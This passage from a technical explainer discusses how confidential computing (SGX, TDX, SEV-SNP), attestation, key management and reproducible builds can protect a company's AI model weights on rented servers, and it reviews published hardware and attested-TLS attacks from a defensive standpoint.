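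They also concluded that a careful developer shouldn't rely on SGX for secure computation on someone else's machine, because its guarantees had too many gaps. That conclusion covers the original version of SGX and every kind of attacker. For the company in the example, side channels are the most serious of these exclusions, because an attacker with root is best placed to use them.

### From 96 MB to 512 GB

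The original SGX was also designed to resist an attacker with a probe on the memory bus. It encrypted enclave memory, detected changes to it and rejected old copies of it. To recognize old copies, the processor kept a counter for each small block of memory and increased it with every write. There were too many counters to fit on the processor chip, so they were stored in ordinary memory, where an attacker could have replaced them along with the data. SGX therefore used an integrity tree, in which a second layer of counters protected the first, a third protected the second, and so on up to a few counters inside the processor. An attacker who restored an old block also had to restore every counter above it, but couldn't reach those inside the processor.

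The integrity tree limited how much memory SGX could protect. *SecScale* (2024) puts the limit at 128 to 256 MB. With a 128 MB limit, about 96 MB was left for enclaves after the processor stored its own security data.

The weights in the example take up 140 GB, about 1,460 times the usable memory. Even the output matrix W from the previous section needs 2.1 GB and would fill it 22 times over. The operating system could move pages in and out, but a model uses essentially all its weights for each token, and 140 GB is about 34 million pages. Swapping them one after another at ten microseconds each would make a single pass through the model take nearly six minutes. The 8-byte numbers that guarantee the pages' freshness would take up 273 MB, which is too much for protected memory, so the processor would have to swap some of them too.

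Johnson and colleagues considered two ways to enlarge the tree. Storing more counters on the chip increases the protected memory only in proportion, so this would require about 1,460 times the space. Adding another layer multiplies the protected memory by eight. Starting from 96 MB, three extra layers would reach 49 GB and four would reach 393 GB. With four extra layers, however, the processor might have to access memory four more times whenever it needed data that wasn't in its cache. The tree would also take up memory that the server's owner had paid for.

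Intel removed the integrity tree from the server version of SGX, often called Scalable SGX. This version can protect 512 GB per processor and 1 TB on a two-processor machine, according to Intel's support page, so the 140 GB of model weights would fit easily.

Johnson and colleagues claim that, as before, an attacker with root can't use software to read enclave memory, alter it or restore its old contents. Without a tree, this last protection depends on preventing aliases, which are two addresses for the same place in memory. An operating system could otherwise use an unprotected address to change what the enclave reads at a protected one. The processor now uses one extra bit to mark each block that an enclave has written. If ordinary software reads such a block, it gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. If an enclave reads a block that ordinary software has written, the processor treats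 this as an attack and disables SGX. The extra bit can't detect two aliased addresses that are both inside the protected range, so trusted firmware checks for those when the machine starts.

The new version of SGX lacks most of the old version's protection against physical attacks. Johnson and colleagues state that it doesn't detect when someone with physical access to the memory changes data or replaces it with an old copy. It still keeps data secret from an attacker who sees the ciphertext only once, but not from one who watches the ciphertext as the data changes, because writing the same content to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Two research teams have since reported physical attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, to Intel.

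This trade gave up little protection against an attacker who has only root, but it removed the protection that mattered against a technician with a probe. Both versions are called SGX, so writing only "we use SGX" in a threat model doesn't make clear whether freshness is guaranteed against physical attacks. The company also can't simply buy a current machine with the older version, since Intel began dropping it from its desktop and laptop processors with the 11th generation, according to *SecScale*.

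Some newer servers restore part of the lost protection. Intel's paper on memory protections for confidential computing (2026) describes an optional mode that stores an authentication code of at least 28 bits with each block. A random change would get past a 28-bit code about once in 268 million attempts. But the code covers only the encrypted data, its location, a few status bits and a key, none of which records when the block was written. An old block with its old code would still pass, so the mode doesn't restore freshness.

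### From one program to a whole operating system

Much of this carries over to the confidential virtual machine that the company will use. Intel TDX relies on the same kind of memory encryption as Scalable SGX, but it can give each virtual machine its own key, while all SGX enclaves on a machine share one. The host still allocates resources, and according to Intel's white paper on TDX, the technology doesn't aim to protect a guest from denial of service by the hypervisor and doesn't defend against physical replay of old memory. AMD SEV-SNP has similar limits. It uses a table of page owners and addresses, much like the one in SGX, to stop a hypervisor from remapping a guest's pages.

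| | First SGX | Scalable SGX | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What runs inside | One program or part of one | One program or part of one | A virtual machine | A virtual machine |
| Who answers the program's system calls | Host | Host | Guest's own kernel | Guest's own kernel |
| Old memory restored by physical attack | Detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Key for sealing data | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

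The host's operating system can no longer return malicious system call results to the company's serving program, because the Linux kernel inside the virtual machine now handles those calls. That kernel still gets its disks, network cards and some information about the processor from the hypervisor, so its drivers can receive malicious data instead. Kisand and Randmets consider this boundary harder to audit. Intel's tools for SGX require a file that lists every call into and out of the enclave, and TDX has no standard equivalent.

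TDX also lacks sealing. A restarted virtual machine can't recover the weight key from a file that only it can open, so it has to get the key from the company's KMS again. This is less convenient, but it lets the company refuse if someone has found a flaw in the old version since the last start.

The biggest difference between SGX and TDX is the size of the trusted computing base (TCB). An SGX enclave can be as small as the code that handles the secret, whereas Kisand and Randmets expect most TDX guests to look much like a regular virtual machine. Suppose an enclave has 50,000 lines of code, the company's virtual machine has 5 million, and both average one exploitable bug per 100,000 lines. The enclave would then be expected to have 0.5 such bugs and the virtual machine 50. The host could attack the virtual machine through any one of these bugs that it can reach, though it couldn't reach all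 of them.

SGX doesn't automatically keep the TCB small. Johnson and colleagues mention that developers had begun to put whole applications in enclaves, which was one reason Intel needed more protected memory. The company running the model could instead move only its key handling into a small enclave beside the virtual machine. This would protect the key from a bug in the guest's kernel, but the same bug would still expose the 140 GB of decrypted weights in the virtual machine's memory.

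## Assuming that the attacker has read the enclave code

A threat model for confidential inference should assume that the attacker has a copy of every program the TEE starts with, because the host must have each program before loading it into protected memory.

According to Intel's developer guide, an SGX enclave arrives on the server as a library file, much like those ordinary Linux programs use. The processor protects the copy in enclave memory, but the original stays on the host's disk. An attacker with root can open that file in a disassembler, a tool that turns machine code into readable instructions. Intel's page for the SGX development kit says that SGX isn't designed to handle reverse engineering and developers have to deal with it themselves.

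Confidential virtual machines have the same weakness. *On (the Lack of) Code Confidentiality in Trusted Execution Environments* (Puddu, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) points out that the hypervisor can see the initial state of an AMD SEV machine, just as the operating system can see the initial state of an SGX enclave. If the company in the example puts everything into its starting image, the host can read the Linux kernel, the GPU drivers and the serving program.

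The attacker can also run the program. Intel warns that anyone may load an enclave. The attacker could start the company's program on another machine and feed it damaged files for months to look for a bug, without the company noticing.

### No secrets in the file

An attacker who has read the serving program can easily steal a key built into it. The program has to use the key, so the attacker can find the decryption function and trace where it gets the key. Scrambling the key doesn't help much, because the code that unscrambles it is in the same file.

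The company can't encrypt the whole enclave file, because the processor can't run encrypted instructions. Part of the file must be readable code that decrypts the rest, and that code needs a key. If the key is in the file, the attacker has it. A sealing key won't work either. As Bauman, Wang and colleagues (2018) note in *SgxElide*, every chip produces a different one, so the company can't use it to encrypt a program before shipping it. The key therefore has to come from a server, such as the company's KMS.

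The same rule covers passwords for a logging service, access tokens for a code repository, and the private key that identifies the server to customers. An attacker who finds that private key in the image can pose as the TEE and read the clinic's letters. The program should generate this key after it starts.

Cryptographers have a much older version of this rule. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published requirements for military ciphers, one of which was that the system should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Kerckhoffs's principle is now usually stated as the rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army could try to keep its cipher machines from the enemy, but the company gives its program to the adversary every time it deploys it. Relying only on keys also makes repairs easier. If a key leaks before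 anyone has copied the encrypted weights, the company can re-encrypt the 140 GB with a new key, which is much less work than redesigning the system.

The principle doesn't require the company to publish anything. A later section considers whether hiding the design still adds some protection.

### A loader for many models

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader, a program that starts without any model. After attestation, it receives the weight key, decrypts the weights and a description of the architecture, and builds the model from them. The architecture is the order and layout of the model's calculations. A description might specify 80 layers, the size of each matrix, and the order of operations in each layer. The loader already contains standard operations such as matrix multiplication and runs them in that order.

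The same loader can serve many models, so its code and its measurement rarely change. If the company retrains its model every month, it only has to encrypt a new file. Nobody needs to audit the program again, and the KMS can keep checking for the same hash.

This design works less well if the company has invented an operation that it wants to keep secret. The loader has no code for the operation, so the company must either add the code to the loader, where the attacker can read it, or send it in with the encrypted model. The second option weakens attestation, because the measurement covers only the loader. If the loader runs any code that arrives with a model, a clinic that checks the hash learns very little about what happens to its letters.

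A loader may accidentally run code from a file it opens, for example if the file is in Pickle, a standard Python format for saving objects. A safer loader accepts only numbers and a fixed list of operations.

### Whether the architecture can stay secret

Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the architecture to stay confidential along with the weights. Encryption hides the description of the architecture, but the host can still see the size of the encrypted file and how quickly the model responds.

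An attacker who sees a 140 GB file and guesses that each weight takes two bytes can work out that the model has about 70 billion weights. Encrypting each matrix separately would reveal more. The output matrix W from the earlier example takes up 2,097,152,000 bytes, so the attacker could work out that it has 1,048,576,000 weights, which matches its dimensions of 128,000 × 8,192. Other pairs of numbers give the same product, but the sizes of the other matrices would help rule them out. The company can hide the matrix sizes by packing everything into one file, and obscure the total size by adding a random amount of padding. With up to 14 GB of padding, the attacker would be unsure of the model's size by about 10%.

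Timing can reveal how the model uses its weights. If the eight GPUs can together read 24 TB of memory a second, reading all 140 GB of weights takes at least 5.8 milliseconds. If the server sends each token as soon as it is ready, the attacker can time the encrypted packets going to one customer. Packets one millisecond apart would mean that the model reads at most 24 GB per token. The attacker could conclude that the model uses only some of its weights for each token, or that it produces several tokens at once. Sending packets at a fixed rate would hide this timing but slow down some answers.

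The company therefore shouldn't count on hiding the general architecture of its model, especially since customers may be able to work out the length of its internal vectors from its answers. Losing this information would be much less serious than losing the weights, because a competitor who knows that the model has 80 layers still has to train its own. The threat model could list the weights as an asset the system must protect and the architecture as one it protects only in part.

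### SgxElide and the Protected Code Loader

Some developers want to hide the program as well, perhaps to stop players from cheating in a game or competitors from copying an algorithm. Aumasson (2016), in *SGX Secure Enclaves In Practice*, suggested that SGX could make programs impossible to reverse-engineer, even though it doesn't encrypt an enclave's code. The developer can do this by sending the secret code as data into an enclave that is already running.

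Bauman and colleagues built a tool that does this almost automatically. After the developer compiles the enclave as usual, the tool overwrites the secret functions with zeros, and the developer signs the result. An attacker who disassembles this file finds the zeros and the code that fetches the missing functions. When the enclave runs, it contacts the developer's server and proves its identity through attestation. The server sends back either the missing code or the key to an encrypted copy on the host's disk, and the enclave writes the original functions over the zeros.

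Bauman and colleagues' tool removes everything except a fixed list of 170 functions that the enclave needs to start and restore itself. They had planned to let developers mark which functions were secret, but worried that developers would make mistakes. They tried the tool on seven small programs, including two games and an AES encryption program, from which it removed 15 of 185 functions. Restoring the code took less than 5 milliseconds in every case, with the server on the same machine. They didn't implement full attestation, without which the server can't distinguish the real enclave from an attacker's program.

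The method also creates a new risk. SGX at the time fixed each memory page's permissions when the host built the enclave, so the pages that held code had to remain writable. An attacker who found a bug that let them write to enclave memory could replace the program. Bauman and colleagues expected the second version of SGX to solve this by letting an enclave change the permissions after restoring its code.

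Intel offers its own tool, the Protected Code Loader, which encrypts the enclave's library file when the developer builds it. A small library inside the enclave decrypts the rest at load time. Intel (2026) explains in its release notes for the SGX development kit that a separate enclave seals the decryption key, and in some configurations must seal it to the author's identity. Anyone who stole the author's signing key could then unseal the decryption key on the same machine and read the hidden code.

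Hiding code is simpler in a confidential virtual machine because the guest's operating system can load new programs at any time. The company could start a small readable image, attest it, and then unlock an encrypted disk that holds the rest of its software.

### How much the running code reveals

An attacker who can't read a program may still be able to work out its instructions by watching it run. Puddu and colleagues tested this with an attacker who controls the operating system and interrupts the enclave after every processor instruction (a later section describes this technique). The attacker records roughly how long each instruction took, whether it read or wrote memory, whether it used the stack (the program's working area), and whether it jumped to another part of the code. The researchers then counted how many different instructions fitted each set of observations.

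They compared native code, which the processor runs directly, with bytecode, which another program has to translate. The bytecode was WebAssembly, which more than 40 programming languages can compile to. An interpreter called WAMR translated it inside an SGX enclave.

One example, a short loop that multiplies numbers, had six instructions in native code. The attacker could narrow the multiplication only to 581 candidate instructions and the jump at the end to 23. Multiplying the counts for all six gives about 200 trillion possible loops, although most of them would make no sense as programs. The bytecode version had 20 instructions. While WAMR loaded them, the attacker could identify 17 with certainty and narrow each of the other three to four candidates, which leaves 64 possible loops.

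Bytecode leaks more partly because the interpreter runs many processor instructions for each bytecode instruction. Loading a single multiplication took 33 processor instructions, which gave the attacker a longer pattern to recognise. WebAssembly also has far fewer instructions than an Intel or AMD processor, so the attacker has fewer possibilities to consider when identifying each one.

The difference was similar across the full instruction sets. For about 80% of native instructions, what the attacker could observe matched more than 100 candidates. Even a hypothetical attacker with perfect timing measurements, who could also see which parts of the processor were busy, could identify no more than about 10% of native instructions. These estimates rely on published measurements of individual processor instructions. An attacker who also knew which sequences compilers usually produce could probably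 do better.

Puddu and colleagues carried out the whole attack on three bytecode programs: a set of cryptographic functions, a chess engine and a program that computes hashes. They first spent about 60 hours recording the patterns of known instructions in their own copy of the interpreter. They then recorded each secret program loading once, which took a couple of minutes per program. From these recordings, they identified 46%, 49% and 50% of the instructions with certainty.

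The attack reveals operations but not the constants that some of them use. In WebAssembly, this is often enough to follow the logic, because most operations take their inputs from the top of the stack. The attack wouldn't reveal the model's weights, which are data, but an attacker could use it to check whether the hidden program contains a library with a known flaw. Puddu and colleagues matched ten small functions from an Ethereum program to a recording of the whole program as it loaded.

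These results weaken an argument for *SgxElide*. Bauman and colleagues claimed that hiding an enclave's code would also protect its data from an operating system that watches its memory accesses, because the attacker has to know the code to interpret those accesses. That may still hold for native code, but an attacker can recover much of a bytecode program and then use it to interpret the accesses.

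The company's serving stack includes Python, which also uses an interpreter. Puddu and colleagues expect Python to leak in a similar way and expect their results to apply to AMD SEV, but they tested neither in a full attack. If the company wants to hide an operation that runs on the processor, it would do better to compile it to native code than to deliver it as Python.

Puddu and colleagues reported their results to four projects that promised to keep code confidential. Enarx and Scone said they were working on defences, and Edgeless acknowledged the report but took no further steps. Veracruz replied that side channels were outside its threat model, though it was clarifying its documentation. A customer who had read only the promise of confidential code wouldn't have known about that exclusion.

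### Why the parties want to read the code

Hiding the program also makes attestation less useful. A measurement is a hash, so it is informative only to someone who knows which code produces it. The company wants to know that this code won't send out its weights, and the clinic wants to know that it won't log patients' letters. With *SgxElide*, the measurement covers the version full of zeros, so the clinic would be approving functions it had never seen. Bauman and colleagues acknowledge that such an enclave could pass an inspection and then unpack malicious code.

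Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to audit the source code, and they describe two arrangements. With shared source, the company and the cloud provider jointly own the code and can both read it, but the clinic has to trust them. With open source, anyone can read the code, so the clinic can check it or pay an expert to. Neither arrangement exposes the weights if the loader is generic.

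Auditing the source doesn't prove that the compiled program matches it, but a reproducible build can. The company compiles the program and publishes the result, then the provider and the clinic compile the same source and compare their files with the published one. The files will be identical if every step is reproducible, including the packaging of the final image. A single timestamp in the file is enough to change the hash.

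Intel's SGX development kit has supported reproducible enclave builds since version 2.6, according to Intel's release notes. The Fedora Project reports that the helper enclaves Intel supplies for SGX also come from a reproducible build environment.

If the build isn't reproducible, an expert can use a tool such as BinDiff to analyse the compiled program and judge whether it matches the source. This takes more skill than checking a reproducible build, and the answer is less certain. Two untampered builds of the same source may differ in thousands of places, and the expert has to decide whether all the differences are harmless.

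### A compromised build machine

An attacker who controls the machine that compiles the serving program can steal the weights without breaking the TEE. The attacker adds a few lines that send out the decrypted weights, and the company unknowingly registers the malicious program's hash with its KMS. Attestation then correctly proves that this program is running, and the KMS sends it the key.

Reading the source code won't reveal this attack, because the attacker has changed only the compiled file. A reproducible build will reveal it if someone repeats the build on a clean machine and gets a different hash. The company has to make this comparison before it registers the hash, since the attacker could steal the weights within minutes of the program starting.

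Reproducible builds fail when the attacker has compromised something the builders share. Suppose two builders each have a 1% chance of using an infected machine. If the infections are independent, the chance that both are infected is 0.01%, and the attacker would also have to make both machines produce the same file. But if both builders download the same infected compiler, their files can match and both contain the malicious code.

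Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk by Aumasson and Merino, who showed that a vendor's tools for building enclaves were downloaded over an unencrypted web connection, so anyone with enough control of the network could have replaced the tools. A saved template for build machines carries a similar risk, because malware in the template spreads to every machine started from it.

Comparing a compiled program with its source is easier to defeat, because the attacker can make a very small change. Removing one length check from the code that reads prompts might be enough to let a customer take over the program. An expert could easily overlook the missing check among thousands of harmless differences. If the expert compiles a reference copy with the same infected compiler, both copies will lack the check and the comparison won't reveal it.

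Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the program needs, which leaves fewer outside components to check. The company should also repeat each build on a machine with different administrators and separately obtained tools, and keep its signing key off both machines. The first draft of its threat model listed "the company's own code" as trusted. The list should also include the build machines, the compiler and any software the company copies into the image, because an attacker who controls any of these could steal the weights without attacking the rented server's hardware.

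## Releasing the weight key only to the right enclave

The KMS on the company's premises now has the hash of a clean build. The host has the build and can copy the encrypted weights at any time, so it lacks only the key. The KMS must send that key to the loader through a server and a network that the attacker controls.

The company uses two keys, an arrangement called envelope encryption. A 32-byte data key encrypts the 140 GB of weights. A master key, which never leaves the KMS, encrypts or "wraps" the data key. To replace the master key, the company has to re-encrypt only the 32-byte data key.

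### How the loader gets the key

The steps below follow a reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, with a few details added. Each step depends on an assumption that the threat model should include.

1. The company encrypts the weights with a random data key, has the KMS wrap that key, and uploads the encrypted file and the wrapped key to the provider's storage. This assumes that the encryption is sound and that no plain copy of the data key remains on the machine that did the work.
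2. The host starts the loader, which generates a temporary key pair. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. This assumes that nobody can predict the loader's random numbers.
3. The KMS sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The loader asks the hardware for an attestation report that covers the nonce and the public key. This assumes that only genuine hardware holds the keys that sign reports (a later section covers attacks that extract them).
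4. The loader sends the report and the wrapped key to the KMS, which checks the signature, the nonce and the measurement. This assumes that the KMS checks them correctly and that the approved program doesn't leak weights.
5. The KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the loader's public key and sends it back. This assumes that only the loader has the private key.
6. The loader decrypts the data key and then the weights. This assumes that the TEE keeps its memory secret for as long as the server runs.

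If m is the measurement, n the nonce, p the public key and H a hash function, the report is

Sign(m, H(n, p))

The host carries every message, so it could replace p with its own public key, but the hash would no longer match and the host can't sign a new report. It could also start its own program and have it request a report for the host's key, but the hardware would put a different m in the report. The nonce stops the host from sending an old report. Without it, an attacker who had once learned a temporary private key could keep using the matching report indefinitely.

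Releasing the weight key safely depends on the guest having unpredictable random numbers. Software inside the guest usually generates the temporary key, and AMD's firmware signs whatever value the guest supplies without interpreting it, so a valid report doesn't show that the key is hard to guess. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. They cite a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success.

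The loader also has to check that it is talking to the real KMS, for example with a certificate built into its measured image. Otherwise the host could pose as the KMS, send its own data key, and have the loader run a different model. Customers would then get answers from a model the attacker chose, though this wouldn't reveal the company's weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of a worse attack, in which a host that poses as a server sends malformed replies to exploit bugs in the programs inside the TEE, including the one that talks to the KMS.

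They also warn that weights exceed the size limits of some encryption methods. AES-GCM, a common one, can safely encrypt only about 69 GB at a time, so the company has to split its file into at least three pieces and use a different starting value for each.

### Where to put the KMS

The cloud provider's key service is the easiest choice. It often supports rules such as "decrypt only for an enclave with this measurement", so the company doesn't have to write code to verify reports. However, the provider can reach the key, as an earlier section explained, and so can anyone who takes over the company's account.

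Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a company on AWS whose administrator account is stolen. The thief finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, looks up which key in AWS's key service protects them, edits that key's policy to allow decryption from the stolen account, and decrypts the weights. This works without touching the enclave, even if the enclave's memory encryption and attestation are flawless, because the key service no longer requires an attestation report.

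Anyone who can edit the key-release policy can give themselves access to the key and decrypt the weights. A company that lists who can use the key should therefore also list who can edit the policy. An attacker might gain that access through a phishing email, a leaked access token or a recruited employee, all of which are much easier than attacking a processor.

The draft threat model puts the KMS on the company's own premises, so someone who steals the cloud account gets only encrypted files. But the company then has to protect the keys itself, secure a connection over the internet, and write or adopt code that verifies attestation reports. A mistake in that code can defeat the other protections. For example, if the code reads the measurement but doesn't verify the signature, an attacker can get the key by forging a report with the right hash.

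This placement makes it harder for an attacker to edit the policy, because the attacker now has to break into a separate system and the company can require two people to approve every change. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it eliminates the risk, but the company's KMS also has a list of approved measurements, and its administrator can add to it.

The KMS can also run inside a TEE on the rented server, where it generates the key and never lets it out, so neither the provider nor the company's own staff can read it. Some TEEs cannot store a secret permanently, so the key exists only in the encrypted memory of a virtual machine. The key is lost if that machine restarts or shuts down, and the host can switch it off at any time. If the company still has the plain weights at its office, it can encrypt and upload them again. If it has destroyed that copy, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for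 the most dangerous models, a power cut would destroy the model. The company could avoid this by keeping the key in several TEEs, but an attacker would then need to break only one of them.

Wherever the KMS runs, the company should log every decryption, because a request at an unexpected time may be the only sign of a theft. The company can also keep the KMS offline until the loader needs it. If the company restarts its server once a week and connects the KMS for ten minutes each time, attackers can reach the KMS for about 0.1% of the week.

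### Debug mode

The signature on a report proves only that genuine hardware produced it. The KMS also has to check what the report contains.

Debug mode, which makes an SGX enclave's memory readable, doesn't change the measurement. A KMS that compares only hashes will therefore send the key to an approved enclave in debug mode. The most likely cause is a rule that someone added for testing and forgot to remove. The company can avoid the problem by testing with dummy weights under a different key.

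The check on the debug setting covers only the moment when the report is made. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on AMD SEV-SNP that lets a malicious host switch on debug mode after attestation without the guest noticing. The attack needs no physical access and worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) does something similar to Intel TDX with a device on the memory bus. The KMS can't detect either attack by reading the debug setting, but it can guard against Fabricked by refusing machines that lack AMD's fix.

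### Patch levels

The host installs the processor's firmware updates, and an attacker who controls the host would want to leave the old firmware in place, so the KMS has to check which version the machine is running. SEV-SNP makes the version hard to fake because the processor derives its signing key from both a secret in the chip and the firmware version. A machine with old firmware can't produce the signature of a newer version. Fabricked can forge other parts of a report, including the measurement, but a KMS that requires the repaired firmware should still reject the report.

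If the KMS doesn't check the version, the attacker can run an old one and exploit flaws that newer versions fix. StackWarp, which researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany disclosed in January 2026, lets a host run its own code inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. AMD had released updates for it in July and October 2025, but some for embedded processors were not due until April 2026, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). A company that required the fix on the day of the disclosure could have had no machine to run on, depending on the processor.

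The best-known measurement of such delays is *SoK*, a 2022 study by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues that is usually called SGX.Fail. It examined how updates for six serious SGX flaws reached users. Intel gave each update to motherboard makers, who had to test it on every product and publish it as part of a new BIOS, the board's start-up software. Across six manufacturers, half of the product lines had an update within about 52 days of a flaw becoming public. Owners often had to install the update by hand, and van Schaik and colleagues suspected that many never did.

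Because of these delays, software makers had to either turn away customers or trust machines with known flaws. PowerDVD, a program that plays Blu-ray discs on PCs, used SGX to hide the discs' decryption keys. Intel's attestation service marked unpatched machines "GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE", but PowerDVD accepted them. Van Schaik and colleagues used a known attack to take the attestation key from such a machine. They could then run PowerDVD's enclaves in an emulator outside SGX, and they extracted the disc keys.

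Their other case is more troubling because strict checking would not have prevented it. The SECRET network, a blockchain worth about $150 million at the time, kept its transactions private with a master secret that it copied into an SGX enclave on every participating machine. Van Schaik and colleagues registered a machine with a flaw that was already public. Intel had not yet changed its attestation service to mark such machines as out of date, so the network accepted the machine and sent it the secret. The researchers extracted the secret and could then decrypt the private state of every contract on the network. Intel had originally planned to make the change as late as March 2023, seven months after the flaw became public. SECRET began to reject machines with the flaw, but it couldn't easily replace the master secret, and it had no way to make old transactions private again.

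The 52-day figure isn't a good estimate for a rented server today. The study counted updates that board makers had published for SGX machines, whereas a cloud provider installs updates on its own servers and may get them before the public does. Cases like PowerDVD's are also becoming rarer, since newer PCs lack SGX. But the lesson from SECRET still applies. The company can't rely on the vendor's verdict alone, so it should follow new disclosures and set its own minimum version, even if this sometimes stops its service.

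Even a one-day grace period is too long if an attacker needs only 112 seconds to copy the weights. If the company can't tolerate an outage, it could rent a second server with a processor from a different manufacturer, since few flaws affect both.

### Withdrawn versions of the loader

Suppose the company finds a bug in version 3 of its loader that lets an attacker take over the program with a malformed prompt. It deploys a fix as version 4 and adds the new hash to the KMS, but nobody removes the old one. An attacker with root who kept a copy of version 3 can start it on up-to-date hardware with debug mode off. The KMS receives an accurate report with an approved hash, so it releases the key, and the attacker uses the old bug to read the weights.

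Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" and describe it as potentially devastating. If the company publishes the loader's source code, repairing the loader makes the attack easier, because anyone can compare the two versions to find the bug. The company should therefore remove the old hash before it publishes the repair.

Removing a hash only prevents future key releases. Any copy of version 3 already running still has the data key in memory, and the host can keep it running. If the attacker may already have exploited the bug, the company has to treat the data key as stolen. Wrapping the same data key with a new master key won't help, so the company has to encrypt the weights again with a new data key and delete the old file. This still doesn't protect the weights if the attacker kept a copy of the old file.

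### Stealing the weights now and decrypting them later

An attacker who copies the encrypted weights today may be able to read them later. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention several ways this could happen, including a break-in at the KMS, a weakness in the encryption method, and quantum computers.

Cryptographers expect AES with a 32-byte key to withstand quantum computers, so the encrypted file is probably safe from them. The message in step 5 is more exposed if the loader's temporary key pair uses RSA or elliptic curves, because a large quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one. The host sees both the public key and the encrypted reply, so it could record them now and recover the data key years later. The company can prevent this by using a newer public-key method designed to resist quantum computers.

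How much this matters depends on how quickly the weights lose value. Weights worth $10 million to a thief today may be worth little in ten years, when better models are available for free. The risk is greater if the model has dangerous abilities or has memorised private data. When the company retires the model, it should destroy the master key and every copy of the data key, so that someone who later breaks into the KMS can't steal them.

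### Which machine is at the other end

A KMS that makes all these checks verifies what code is running and on what kind of hardware, but not who owns the machine. It would therefore also send the key to an attacker who had bought a genuine, fully patched server to take apart.

In 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that a similar gap weakens attested TLS. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, a server normally presents a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to a name such as cloud.example.com. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so that a client such as the clinic can also check what software the server runs. News coverage conflated two attacks. For instance, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) introduces the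 flaw as a diversion attack but then gives a separate paper's results for relay attacks.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed internet standard, both of which send the attestation report in place of the ordinary certificate. The client therefore learns which program it has reached but not which server. An attacker who controls the network can divert the clinic's connection to any server, anywhere, that runs the same program in a TEE.

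Sardar and his co-authors found this with ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks. *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025) lists the model's assumptions: the attacker could obtain a server's long-term key or a processor's attestation key, and the client knew the correct measurements. The analysis shows how far the damage spreads once somebody has one of those keys, not how to steal one. With these protocols, one compromised TEE anywhere is enough to attack every connection, whereas a thief who breaks into a server with an ordinary certificate can impersonate only that server. Suppose one TEE in 10,000 has leaked its attestation key. The clinic's own server has a 0.01% chance of being affected, but an attacker who can try 10,000 machines has a 63% chance of finding at least one that is.

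The remedy is to require the same server to present both a certificate for its name and a report for its code. This is hard because the TLS message in which a server proves that it holds its private key has room for only one signature.

### Relay attacks

In a relay attack, the client checks a report from the right machine but sends its data to the wrong one. Suppose the company's KMS opens a TLS connection to the server, asks for a report, and sends the data key over the same connection. The host answers the connection itself, passes the KMS's nonce to the real loader, and forwards the genuine report it gets back. The KMS approves the report and sends the data key, which the host can read because it holds the keys to that connection.

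To prevent this, the report has to be tied to the connection. If a client accepts a report over a connection with secret x, and the TEE issued the report for a connection with secret y, the protocol must guarantee that

x = y

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, analysed seven ways to tie a report to a connection during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. They used a nonce, the server's temporary public key, a value derived from the client's first message, or a combination of these. None of them prevented relay attacks. Some products used such methods, and the draft by Sardar and colleagues records how they stood in September 2026:

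| System | What the report was tied to | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp | A nonce; later a nonce and the server's key | Still vulnerable |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | A nonce and the server's key | Still vulnerable |
| Cocos AI | A nonce and the server's key | Published warnings in March and August |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's sample code | A nonce and the server's key | Archived in July |

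The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively without finding the problem. On September 4, another vendor, Privasys, stopped performing attestation during the handshake. The proposed standard was withdrawn in July.

The flaw has an official severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues compare this with 5.9 for Fabricked and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores don't reflect how much the attack depends on what the report contains. The attacker only has to forward messages if the report contains just a nonce, but needs the server's temporary private key if the report also contains the matching public key. Vulners' *CVE-2026-33697* includes the need for this private key in its description of the flaw in Cocos AI.

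That condition makes the attack less alarming for the company's weights. In step 5, the KMS encrypts the data key with the public key from the report, so a host that only forwards messages can't read the data key. An attacker who can take the private key from the loader's memory can probably take the data key too, so the attack adds little. It matters more if the private key leaks another way, for instance because someone outside the TEE generated it or the random numbers were poor. The clinic has more reason to worry, since it may send its letters over a connection that is vulnerable to the attack.

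Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol, not attestation itself. That fairly describes the relay attacks, but diversion is harder to dismiss because the client can't determine from the attestation report whose machine produced it.

### Proposed fixes

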